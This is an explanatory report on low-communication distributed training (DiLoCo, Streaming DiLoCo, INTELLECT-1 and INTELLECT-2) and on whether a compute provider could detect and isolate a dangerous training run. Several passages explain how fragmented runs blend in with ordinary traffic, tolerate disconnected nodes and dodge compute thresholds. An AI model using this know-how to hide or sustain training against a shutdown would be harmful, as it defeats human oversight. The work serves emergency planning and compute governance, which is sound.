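# Geographically distributed and decentralized AI training, and whether one provider can isolate a training run

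## Why a training run used to sit in one place, and what isolating it means

Geographically distributed training means training one AI model on computers in several distant places at once. Until recently, developers of large models mostly kept each training run inside a single data center, because the chips had to exchange enormous amounts of data every few seconds. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that cut this traffic by a factor of hundreds. Companies and volunteers have used these methods to train models with billions of parameters on machines in different countries, over ordinary internet connections.

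This matters for emergency planning, because a government or the developer itself might conclude that a training run had become dangerous and had to stop at once. An obvious place to turn is the provider, the company or person whose machines run the job. That could be a large cloud, a small data center or a volunteer with a graphics card at home. The provider could isolate the job, which means cutting its machines off from the network and from each other so that the job can neither continue nor spread. A provider that holds only part of the job can isolate only that part, and it is much less clear what that would achieve. The evidence comes from public, lawful training runs, none of which was an out-of-control system, but an emergency response would probably deal with much the same machinery.

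### How the work divides

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts those numbers. The chips process a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and compute a small change to each parameter that would have improved the predictions. This list of changes is called the gradient, and applying it to the parameters is called an update. The process then repeats with the next batch. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 updates.

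No single chip can hold a model of that size, let alone train it in a reasonable time, so developers split the work across many chips. In data parallelism, each copy of the model, or replica, reads a different share of the batch and computes its own gradient. The replicas then average their gradients and all apply the same result, which keeps them identical. A replica may fill many chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), one replica occupied 128 chips for most of the main training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. It processed its share of a batch, 16 passages of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), in about 6.2 seconds.

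Pipeline parallelism instead splits the model by layer, with each layer working on the output of the one before. One group of machines holds the first few layers, the next group holds the next few, and so on. Each group, or stage, passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage, and gradients then travel back the other way. *ReCycle* (2024), a paper on training through hardware failures, notes that this scheme needs less bandwidth than data parallelism, because stages exchange data only at the boundaries between them. Large runs commonly combine data and pipeline parallelism with tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within a layer and usually stays inside one server.

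### What the links have to carry

In ordinary data parallelism, the gradient has one number for each model parameter. For Llama, that is 405 billion numbers at two bytes each, or about 810 gigabytes. Every replica has to send its gradient and receive the averaged one for each batch. Scher and Thiergart calculate that this requires roughly 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A data center can handle this load because links between chips often exceed 400 gigabits per second and each replica has many chips, but an ordinary internet connection is far too slow.

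Epoch AI shows how hopeless with a short calculation. Take an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), typical for a household, and allow ten minutes for synchronization after every batch, which is already absurdly generous when the batch itself takes seconds. In ten minutes the line carries 36 billion bits. Half of that goes on sending gradients and half on receiving them, and each parameter takes 32 bits:

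60 Mbps × 600 seconds ÷ 2 ÷ 32 bits ≈ 560 million parameters

Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million. Llama 3.1 405B is around 700 times larger. For DeepSeek-V3, each update would take about eight days on the same line, and the whole run would take some 5,000 years. The assumed speed is realistic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a measured average US upload speed of 57 Mbps in April 2026. A better connection doesn't help much. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a business line at 10 gigabits per second can move the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in just under a second, which is about as long as anyone would want to wait.

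Chips sit idle while replicas synchronize. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of a replica that computes for 4 seconds per batch and then spends 60 seconds synchronizing over the internet, so its chips work 6.25% of the time. Even a one-second synchronization would leave them idle for a fifth of the run.

Pipeline parallelism reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each token passes between two stages of Llama as a list of 16,384 two-byte numbers. For one replica's share of a batch, the stages send about 4.3 gigabytes in each direction, compared with 810 gigabytes for the gradient. A 60 Mbps upload would still take nearly ten minutes to send 4.3 gigabytes, for a batch that otherwise takes six seconds. Pipelines are also more sensitive to delay, because their stages must pass data repeatedly during a batch, whereas replicas exchange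 data only at the end.

So developers put their chips in one place. Rahman adds that this also lets staff maintain all the hardware at one site, and that chips that share memory recover more easily from faults. A rich enough company can avoid the constraint by laying its own fiber. Epoch AI describes a network of 23 American sites along 4,800 kilometers of cable, with links of 6 million gigabits per second, and estimates that it would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Other developers had to wait for methods such as DiLoCo, which let replicas synchronize rarely.

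### Recognizing a job and halting it

In an emergency, a provider would need to recognize that its machines are running part of a particular job, and to halt that job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, treats these as separate capacities, verification and enforcement. A provider can do either without the other. It might cut off a customer based on intelligence from a law enforcement agency, having noticed nothing itself, or it might spot a violation and only report it.

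A host that held the whole run was well placed to do both. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to look to its host like tens of thousands of AI chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data among themselves in characteristic patterns, and sending little to the outside world. The provider can see all of this without reading the customer's code. Billing records show how many chips a customer has and for how long, and the providers the researchers interviewed said they often already collect the rest to keep their services running well. This information is enough to recognize a large training run, but not to tell what the model is learning.

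Halting a run was even simpler. The same study rates cutting off an account as "highly feasible", since providers control their hardware both physically and through software, and they use this power widely. Even when a customer rents a bare machine and supplies all the software, the provider still controls the network, so it could isolate the machines without the customer's cooperation. If every replica is in the building, that ends the run. The main gap is that isolation can't contain a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters from which training can resume) that someone has already moved elsewhere.

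If the same host runs only a fragment of the job, it sees a modest customer with a steady load, and it probably has plenty of those. Its records cover only the computing it supplied, not the size of the whole job. The fragment must now exchange traffic with the outside, but that traffic may not stand out either. Rahman models a run of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The run is split across groups of machines, with each group equivalent to at most 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each group needs less than 40 Mbps, which an average American home connection could carry. A regulator who found one of these groups might still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. Heim and colleagues think it is relatively straightforward to trace a run across several data centers of one provider. Tracing a run across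 several providers is much harder because somebody has to combine their records, and researchers dispute how much a provider could detect alone.

A tip from outside might help a provider recognize the training run, but it would not enable the provider to halt it. The provider still fully controls its own machines, but they now run only part of the job. Under data parallelism, every replica contains the full model, so isolating one replica removes a worker and leaves the model intact on all the others.

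Whether the other machines keep training depends on the software. In the simplest form of data parallelism, every replica waits for every gradient, so one missing machine stalls the whole run. This would help an emergency responder stop the run, but developers have strong everyday reasons to prevent such stalls. Meta counted 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. One remedy that Rahman reviews is to proceed once some fraction of the replicas, say 90%, have sent their gradients, and to add the late results to the next batch. Software that tolerates broken machines in this way will tolerate machines that a provider deliberately disconnects equally well, at least until too many are disconnected at once.

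With pipeline parallelism, a single host may have more power to interrupt the run, because removing its stage breaks the pipeline unless another machine holds the same layers. But the host holds only part of the model, so it has even less information for working out what the whole model is.

### One operator or many

How much depends on the providers also depends on whether anyone else can stop the run. Kryś and colleagues complain that policy debates run together two arrangements that use the same technical methods. In distributed training, one organization coordinates work across physically distant sites. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute machines and no central body coordinates them. The paper sorts runs along two axes, the number of parties and the number of locations, with these examples:

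| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

Other writers use these terms more loosely. Epoch AI, for instance, applies "decentralized" even to training across a single company's chain of data centers, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed.

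In an emergency, the owner of a distributed run can order every site to stop, so providers would need to isolate the run only if the owner could not or would not act. A fully decentralized run would have no such owner. New machines could join without anyone's approval and get the current state of the model from their peers, and the network would reorganize itself around any machines that dropped out. Kryś and colleagues see "no obvious point of accountability or intervention" in such a system.

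But they also report that no training protocol had reached that state by mid-2025. Most networks still had a central server that synchronized the replicas, a central organization that assigned work and monitored the machines, or both. INTELLECT-1 is in the decentralized corner of the table because of who owned its hardware and where it was, which does not settle whether shutting down one component would have stopped the run. Assessing that for any actual run requires knowing which components all the participants depend on and who hosts them. Shutting down one of those shared services might disrupt the run more than removing any number of ordinary participants.

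### Copies already in use

Running a finished model requires far less contact between sites than training it, because only text has to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B would take in about 85 kilobytes of text per second. The same group's gradient traffic during ordinary training would be roughly 1.5 million times as much. The estimate is rough, and newer training methods narrow the gap. Even if they cut training traffic 10,000-fold, which Scher and Thiergart think is likely possible, training would still need about 150 times as much bandwidth as running the model.

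Separate copies of a finished model also have no gradients to average, so they don't need to communicate with one another. Each needs only enough chips to hold the model in memory, which was around ten for some of the best models of 2024. Halting a training run therefore doesn't stop copies already in use, and a responder would have to find and isolate the host of each one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the legal compute thresholds in American, European and British AI rules all apply to training, and that none imposes an obligation on running the model afterwards.

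## DiLoCo: training with rare synchronization

In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), replicas typically combine their results every 30 to 500 batches instead of after every batch, and each trains alone in between. Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced the method at Google DeepMind in *DiLoCo* (2023), and several of the largest internet training runs have since used versions of it.

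The basic idea comes from local SGD, an older method in which several workers train independently and average their parameters only occasionally. Each worker uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, which takes a small step against the gradient of each batch. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that on convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, this converges as fast as averaging after every step. The number of averaging rounds can fall by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 64,000 steps might need only about 250 rounds. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem. However, researchers in federated learning, which trains models on phones without collecting the phones' data, had been averaging neural networks in much the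 same way since 2017. Most of this work averaged every 20 steps or fewer, and results with many workers were mixed.

### One round of training

DiLoCo keeps the local SGD scheme but uses far more local steps and better optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into updates. Here, θ denotes the shared parameters at the start of a round, k the number of replicas, and H the number of inner steps. A round goes as follows.

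1. Every replica copies θ.
2. Replica i takes H inner steps on its own share of the data and ends up with parameters θᵢ. It exchanges nothing with the other replicas during this time.
3. It computes its pseudo-gradient, the total change since the round began: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k
5. The outer optimizer applies the average to the shared parameters: v ← μv + Δ, and then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)
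6. The next round starts from the new θ.

Step 3 subtracts the new parameters from the old ones, so the outer optimizer can treat Δ like an ordinary gradient and step against it. In step 5, v is the momentum, a running total of past averages. The constant μ sets how much of v carries over from round to round, and η sets the size of the outer step. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new θ is the average of the replicas' parameters, as in local SGD.

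Suppose one parameter starts the round at 2.0 and two replicas end it at 1.4 and 1.8. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4, so plain averaging would move the parameter to 1.6. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues chose, μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, the first outer step is 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.53, which moves the parameter to about 1.47. This step overshoots the average, and in later rounds momentum builds up in directions where successive rounds agree. They also tried plain averaging, which performed poorly.

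DiLoCo uses AdamW for the inner steps. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, scales each parameter's change according to the recent size of its gradients. Each replica keeps its own record of those sizes, because sharing the records too would triple the data sent for no significant gain.

### Why averaging still works after hundreds of steps

After 500 separate steps, the replicas have different parameters, and averaging them may not produce a good model. Starting from the same point helps. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares the outer step to model merging, which averages several specialized versions of one trained model. Versions with a common starting point tend to stay in the same basin of the error surface, so the points between them also have low error. DiLoCo merges the replicas every round, so they are never more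 than H steps from a shared starting point.

Averaging also reduces noise. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) splits each pseudo-gradient into an expected part and a random part, which comes from the batches the replica happened to draw. If all the replicas draw from the same pool of text, the expected part is the same for each, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The random parts are independent, so averaging over k replicas divides their variance by k.

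The measurements fit this picture only loosely. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues found that pseudo-gradients became more alike as H grew from 250 to 1,000, and guessed that longer local training evens out the noise of single batches. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reports that in larger models the pseudo-gradients were nearly perpendicular to one another for most of the run. Even so, in one of its tests the average of the replicas had a loss of 2.68, compared with 2.77 for a single replica (loss measures prediction error, so lower is better). So even between synchronizations, a host's copy of the model is only slightly worse than the shared one.

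Drift makes the model's predictions worse, but the effect grows slowly as synchronization becomes rarer. In the 2023 tests, synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, roughly the number of likely next words the model is choosing among.

### The 2023 experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. For the main test they took a 150-million-parameter model that had already trained for 24,000 steps and gave a copy to each of eight replicas. Each replica then took another 64,000 steps on a different kind of text, with H set to 500. The whole run needed just 128 synchronizations. The researchers compared it with three ways of continuing from the same model without DiLoCo:

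| Method | Total compute | Steps in sequence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than data parallelism with the same amount of compute and 500 times less communication. As the last row shows, a single replica training for eight times as long did better still with the same compute, so DiLoCo was faster but used compute somewhat less efficiently. Adding replicas also soon stopped helping much. Going from eight replicas to 64 took eight times as much compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

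The team also disrupted the training on purpose. In one test, each replica had a 50% chance of failing to deliver its pseudo-gradient in any given round, and when it failed, it continued from its own parameters. Final perplexity was only 2.1% worse than with perfect communication. In another test, the number of replicas dropped from eight to four halfway through. The result was about as good as when the number rose from four to eight, which used the same total compute. Kryś and colleagues note that this tolerance suits networks whose contributors come and go. On this evidence, partially isolating a run by cutting off half its replicas midway would remove the computing those replicas would have supplied but do little other harm.

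However, the experiment relied on a single server, connected to all the machines, to perform the outer step. Isolating that server would have stopped the eight replicas from combining their work, at least until somebody set up a replacement, though each could have kept training on its own.

### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, a replica sends nothing for H steps and then has to send an update for the entire model at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later redesign for surviving hardware failures, notes that DiLoCo divides total traffic by H but leaves the peak as high as before. If the link is too slow for the burst, the chips have to wait. Streaming DiLoCo, which the Google team published in January 2025, addresses this with three changes.

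The first is to synchronize the model in parts. The researchers divided it into fragments of three layers each and synchronized each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, one synchronizes at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each parameter still goes 100 steps between synchronizations, so the total traffic is unchanged, but a model with 24 layers sends only an eighth of its parameters at a time.

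Replicas also no longer wait for the exchange to finish. Each replica sends its fragment, continues training, and receives the averaged result one or more steps later. Its own copy of the fragment has changed by then, so it blends the two, for example half and half. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, although the researchers advise a delay of no more than five.

Finally, replicas send each value in the pseudo-gradient as a 4-bit number, enough for a sign and a rough magnitude. They convert the values back to 32 bits before adding them. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, this rounding did no measurable harm, but dropping values at random did.

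With all three changes and H = 100, two replicas of a 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 250 billion tokens, reached the same loss as ordinary data parallelism (2.45) while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Synchronizing rarely cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and sending each number in fewer bits cut it by another factor of 4. The researchers estimate that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, data parallelism would have taken 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo under nine.

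Streaming DiLoCo still needs its replicas to run in lockstep. In these experiments the replicas averaged directly among themselves, and in that setup a slow or failed replica can delay or halt the whole run, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Isolating one replica could therefore stall the rest, as in the simplest data parallelism, until the operator restarted the run without it.

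### How much traffic a host would see

A simple formula gives the average traffic that one replica sends. In each synchronization it sends one value per parameter, and it does so once every H steps:

traffic = (N × b) ÷ (c × H × t)

Here N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits per value, c the factor saved by any further compression, and t the duration of an inner step in seconds. The replica also receives a similar amount. If the chips pause to synchronize, the interval lengthens and the average falls slightly. The amount sent also depends on how the replicas carry out the averaging. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard lower bound that multiplies the model's size by 2 × (1 − 1/R) for R participants. This factor is 1 for two participants and approaches 2 for many.

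For a 100-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues assumed in 2025 that an inner step would take 4.9 seconds. With 4-bit values, H = 100 and no further compression, the formula gives:

100 billion × 4 bits ÷ (100 × 4.9 seconds) ≈ 0.8 gigabits per second

Ordinary data parallelism with 16-bit values would need about 327 gigabits per second. The team's own simulator gives similar figures. In the simulation, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time requires a link of 1.1 gigabits per second with Streaming DiLoCo and 391 with data parallelism. A household upload speed of 60 Mbps is still about 14 times too slow, but a small data center could have a fast enough link.

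Raising H lowers the average traffic a host could observe, but not the size of each burst. In the example, a host of plain DiLoCo with 4-bit values would see a replica send 50 gigabytes about every eight minutes and almost nothing in between, and the chips would sit idle during each transfer. Doubling H would make these bursts half as frequent. Sending the model in fragments replaces each large burst with 36 small ones of about 1.4 gigabytes, one every two or three steps, and overlapping the transfers with computation keeps the chips busy throughout. The total traffic stays the same, but the most conspicuous periodic pattern disappears from both the network records and the chips' activity.

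Compression shrinks each transfer, regardless of how often the machines synchronize. Using 4 bits per value instead of 32 cuts traffic eightfold, and methods such as SparseLoCo cut it further by sending only the most significant values.

How long a step takes depends largely on the host's hardware. If a replica had a tenth as many chips and did the same work per step, each step would take about 49 seconds and average traffic would fall to around 80 Mbps. Small hosts therefore send and receive less data per second, even though each synchronization still covers the whole model, but their replicas also train more slowly.

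In the 2025 simulations, the average data rate increases only slightly with model size. A 1-billion-parameter model takes 0.1 seconds per step and sends an average of 0.4 gigabits per second. The 100-billion-parameter model is 100 times larger, but its steps take 49 times as long, so it sends only about twice as much data per second. A host that measured only the average rate would have trouble distinguishing the two models.

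### The cost in quality

If splitting a run among many replicas made the model much worse, developers would have good reason to use only a few large hosts. The main evidence on this comes from Charles and colleagues at Google, who trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas. They fixed the amount of text for each model size, set H to 30, and tuned the settings for each combination. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism:

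| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Adding replicas makes the model worse, but less so for larger models. With two replicas, DiLoCo slightly outperforms data parallelism at the larger sizes. The outer momentum probably explains this, since it also improved training with a single replica, where there is nothing to average. Kryś and colleagues take the smaller penalty at larger sizes as a sign that low-communication training might remain competitive as models grow. With four replicas, however, the penalty stops shrinking after 2.4 billion parameters, possibly only because the two largest models were tuned less carefully.

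Removing even a 1% or 2% difference in loss takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI interprets these results to mean that going from one replica to eight has about the same effect as a 1.5-fold reduction in training compute. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data supports this. In the formula, loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas, so using eight replicas raises the predicted loss by 2.4%. To offset that, a developer would need a model about 28% larger, trained on 28% more text, which takes roughly 1.6 times the compute (1.28 × 1.28). The actual gap between eight replicas and data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters was smaller, and by the same reasoning corresponds to a factor of about 1.25.

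Epoch AI also extends the estimate to 10,000 nodes and arrives at a sixfold increase in compute, a figure it calls naive. The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Tests with more replicas suggest that the compute needed can rise much faster. Horoi and colleagues trained a model with 178 million parameters on up to 128 replicas. At eight replicas, the loss was 2.4% higher than with data parallelism, in line with the Google results for that size. At 128, it was 16.5% higher. Going by the Google scaling law, closing a gap that wide would take more than 20 times the compute, while the naive rule predicts less than three times. However, the setup was harsh because the researchers divided a fixed batch among the replicas, so at 128 each replica had only two passages of text per step.

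Small batches, more than drift, seem to be the main cause of the higher loss. Belilovsky and colleagues had 64 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model average their parameters after every step, which gave them no time to drift apart. With AdamW, the loss was still almost 10% above data parallelism, compared with 11% when they synchronized every 30 steps. The outer step also differed between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact. Small batches raise the loss because each replica's optimizer rescales its own noisy gradient before any averaging. Data parallelism averages the gradients first, which removes much of the noise, and then rescales the result.

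A better inner optimizer can therefore recover most of the lost quality. With 96 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, AdamW's final loss was 12% higher than it was with ordinary data parallelism. For SPlus, an optimizer that handles this noise better, the gap was 2.1%, and its final loss was within 1% of AdamW's data-parallel result. If this holds for larger models, the drop in quality will do little to discourage developers from spreading a run over dozens of hosts.

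None of these studies trained a model close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so their results may not hold at that scale. The tests with lost messages and departing replicas, which matter most for isolation, used models of at most 400 million parameters, as did the tests with H of 500 or more. Experiments with 64 or more replicas stopped at 512 million parameters, and the Google scaling study used eight replicas only up to 2.4 billion. Streaming DiLoCo tested its combination of fragments, overlap and 4-bit values on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with two replicas. The figures for 100 billion parameters come from a simulation of computing and network time, which can't show how well such a model would learn.

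## INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2: rented machines on several continents

In the fall of 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a language model on machines in five countries. The model, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the largest model in the original DiLoCo experiments. Outside sponsors supplied the machines, and they joined and left during training. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to estimate what a single host would have seen.

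The run lasted 42 days and covered 1 trillion tokens. It began on 4 nodes and reached 14. Each node was a server with eight H100 chips and held a full copy of the model. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP (arithmetic operations), about 1/170 of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The model was unremarkable for its time. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. LLaMA-7B, which Meta had trained on the same amount of text by 2023, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute, so training over long-distance links doesn't seem to have wasted much compute.

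### Who supplied the machines

Thirty sponsors contributed computing, including companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Arcee AI, which also helped fine-tune the result. But Jaghouar and colleagues thank 26 contributors, about 20 of them only by online handle. Few individuals own a server with eight H100s, so most of these people had probably rented one. In its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute through its own platform and promised to make it easier later for people to bring their own hardware.

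A sponsor who rents a server can stop paying for it, but only the data center that runs it can isolate it. The nodes were in at most eight data centers, so when there were 14 nodes, at least one data center held more than one. Fewer data centers than sponsors could therefore have isolated nodes, and a responder with only the list of sponsors would still have had to find out where the machines were.

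The data centers were in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. Jaghouar and colleagues name only the United States, so it is impossible to say how much of the run each government could have reached. They also report timings for synchronization among American nodes alone, so the US government may have had jurisdiction over every node for part of the run.

### How nodes joined, left and failed

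Each node sent a heartbeat signal every two seconds to a central key-value store, a small database that tracked which nodes were in the run. If a node was silent for six seconds, the software dropped it. A node leaving on purpose sent a final message so the others didn't have to wait. If a node failed during a synchronization, the rest tried again without it. The software would have treated an isolated server the same way.

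Each new node downloaded the current parameters and optimizer state directly from another node. The team tried letting the other nodes keep training during the download, with the new node joining at the next outer step and contributing a pseudo-gradient of zero. This worked, but the new node's loss jumped slightly in its first steps, so the team chose to pause the whole run for each download, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The pauses took up little training time because new nodes joined only every few days.

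The worst disruption came when 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once. Training became unstable, and the team went back to a saved checkpoint. Halving the number of replicas partway through the 2023 DiLoCo experiment had not caused this kind of damage, but the researchers had removed those replicas on a schedule. Jaghouar and colleagues don't explain the instability, but they describe a weakness in their software that may have contributed. Each of a node's eight chips formed a separate group with its counterparts in other nodes and synchronized within that group. If only some of the groups detected a failure, chips in the same node could end up with different lists of surviving nodes.

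So when a third of the machines suddenly dropped out, this run had to restart from its last checkpoint and lost any work done since then. It later grew to 14 nodes.

### Checking the traffic figures

A node took about 38 minutes for 100 inner steps, or 22.8 seconds per step. Had the nodes exchanged 32-bit gradients after every step, as in ordinary data parallelism, the traffic formula for DiLoCo gives:

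10 billion × 32 bits ÷ 22.8 seconds ≈ 14 gigabits per second

INTELLECT-1 synchronized every 100 steps and sent 8-bit values:

10 billion × 8 bits ÷ (100 × 22.8 seconds) ≈ 35 megabits per second

The second figure is 400 times smaller, which matches the reduction that Jaghouar and colleagues report.

Each node sent 18.6 gigabytes per synchronization, instead of the 10 it would have sent if it had sent each parameter's value once, as both calculations assume. The nodes averaged their pseudo-gradients by passing partial sums around a ring, which with 14 participants multiplies the data each node sends by 2 × (1 − 1/14), or about 1.86. Averaged over the whole cycle, including the synchronization itself, each node sent about 54 Mbps. This is close to the upload speed of an ordinary American home, though each node also had eight H100s.

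The 35 Mbps figure also spreads the traffic evenly over the computing phase. The nodes actually sent it all in one burst afterwards, and how long this took depended on where they were. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the technical report, and the last divides 18.6 gigabytes by the time taken:

| Location of nodes | Median synchronization | Share of time computing | Average sending rate during the burst |
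|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 1.4 gigabits per second |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 0.4 gigabits per second |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 0.3 gigabits per second |

Elsewhere in the report, Jaghouar and colleagues give the global synchronization time as 7 minutes and as 10, but only the median of 469 seconds, nearly 8 minutes, agrees with their 83%. Before the run, Prime Intellect had expected synchronization to take less than a minute. Links between nodes topped out at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, but they sometimes slowed without warning, and a ring is only as fast as its slowest link. The software kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to avoid the slow ones.

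### What one host would have seen

A data center hosting one node had a customer using eight chips, a very small account for a cloud company. The chips worked steadily for 38 minutes, then sat idle for about 8 minutes while the server sent nearly 19 gigabytes and received the same amount. This cycle repeated day and night, roughly 930 times over the full run, judging by the number of training steps. The server also sent a longer burst of data whenever a new node copied the model from it. The parameters and the two values AdamW stores for each come to about 120 gigabytes at 32 bits per value, so a transfer lasting 30 to 60 minutes would have run at 270 to 530 Mbps.

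Someone looking for this pattern could have found it in ordinary network and power records. All the nodes communicated through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypted the content, but a host who guessed the method could have estimated the model's size from the size of the bursts. The connection records might have been even more useful. A node passed training data only to its neighbors in the ring, but the speed tests presumably connected it to all the others. Its host may therefore have had a list of most of the machines in the run, except any that the VPN service reached through its own relays. In an emergency, responders could have used that list to find the other hosts.

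None of this investigation was necessary at the time, because Prime Intellect announced the run and showed its progress on a public dashboard. A host that isolated its node at the peak would have removed at most a fourteenth of the run's computing power and up to 38 minutes of work that the node had not yet shared. The isolated node would still have held a complete copy of the model.

### The parts that every node relied on

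The 2023 DiLoCo experiment used one server to perform the outer step. In INTELLECT-1, the nodes averaged among themselves, and each then applied the same outer step on its own processor. But they all depended on the key-value store and on the VPN, which was supplied by the company Tailscale. The communication software worked only over a private network, so if Tailscale had closed the account, the nodes would probably have lost contact with one another. Tailscale may therefore have had more power to interrupt the run than any single data center, even though it supplied none of the chips.

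The interruption might not have lasted. Every node had the full model, Prime Intellect also uploaded checkpoints to remote storage, and the team could have moved the nodes to another network. It already had a reason to move them because the VPN slowed traffic between continents. By the time the report came out, the team was writing replacement software that would work over the public internet without a shared VPN and handle departing nodes automatically.

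Prime Intellect was the other common element. It chose the data and settings and decided when to restart. Although many parties owned the machines, Prime Intellect could have canceled the run by itself.

### INTELLECT-2: outsiders generate, one cluster trains

For its next model, Prime Intellect gave most of the work to machines that never exchanged gradients. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to further train QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Qwen. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

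Each round used 256 mathematics and coding problems with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 attempts in all. An attempt earned 1 point if it was correct and 0 if not, with a deduction for missing a target length. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeeded, training favored those 4 over the other 12. If all 16 earned the same reward, there was nothing to compare, so the software discarded them and the machines kept generating attempts until they had a full batch.

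The machines that generate attempts don't need to contact one another, just as copies of a finished model don't. Updating the parameters takes more memory and fast links between chips, so the team did that on its own trusted cluster and left the generating to outsiders. A round went as follows.

1. The trainer sent out the latest parameters, 62 gigabytes in all, through a set of relay servers. Reaching every generating machine took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps.
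2. The generating machines looked up which round still needed attempts, produced some, and uploaded them to shared storage.
3. Validators, also under the team's control, checked samples of the uploads. The software expelled any machine whose work failed.
4. The trainer read the accepted attempts, updated the parameters eight times, and sent out the result.

While the trainer worked on one batch, the generators produced another using parameters from at least two rounds earlier. Training on attempts from a slightly outdated model might have been harmful, but in a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds made no visible difference to the rewards.

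The validators allowed the run to accept work from strangers. Each machine recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens as it generated text. A validator then ran the text through its own copy of the model and compared fingerprints, which would differ if the machine had used a model that needed less compute. This check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once.

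The generators did four to four and a half times as much computing as the trainer. A machine with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards was enough to take part, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*. A fast connection mattered more, because at 100 Mbps the parameters would take 83 minutes to arrive and would probably be out of date by then. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes, but Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors, so many of the nodes probably had the same owner. Eight of the 18 had also supported INTELLECT-1.

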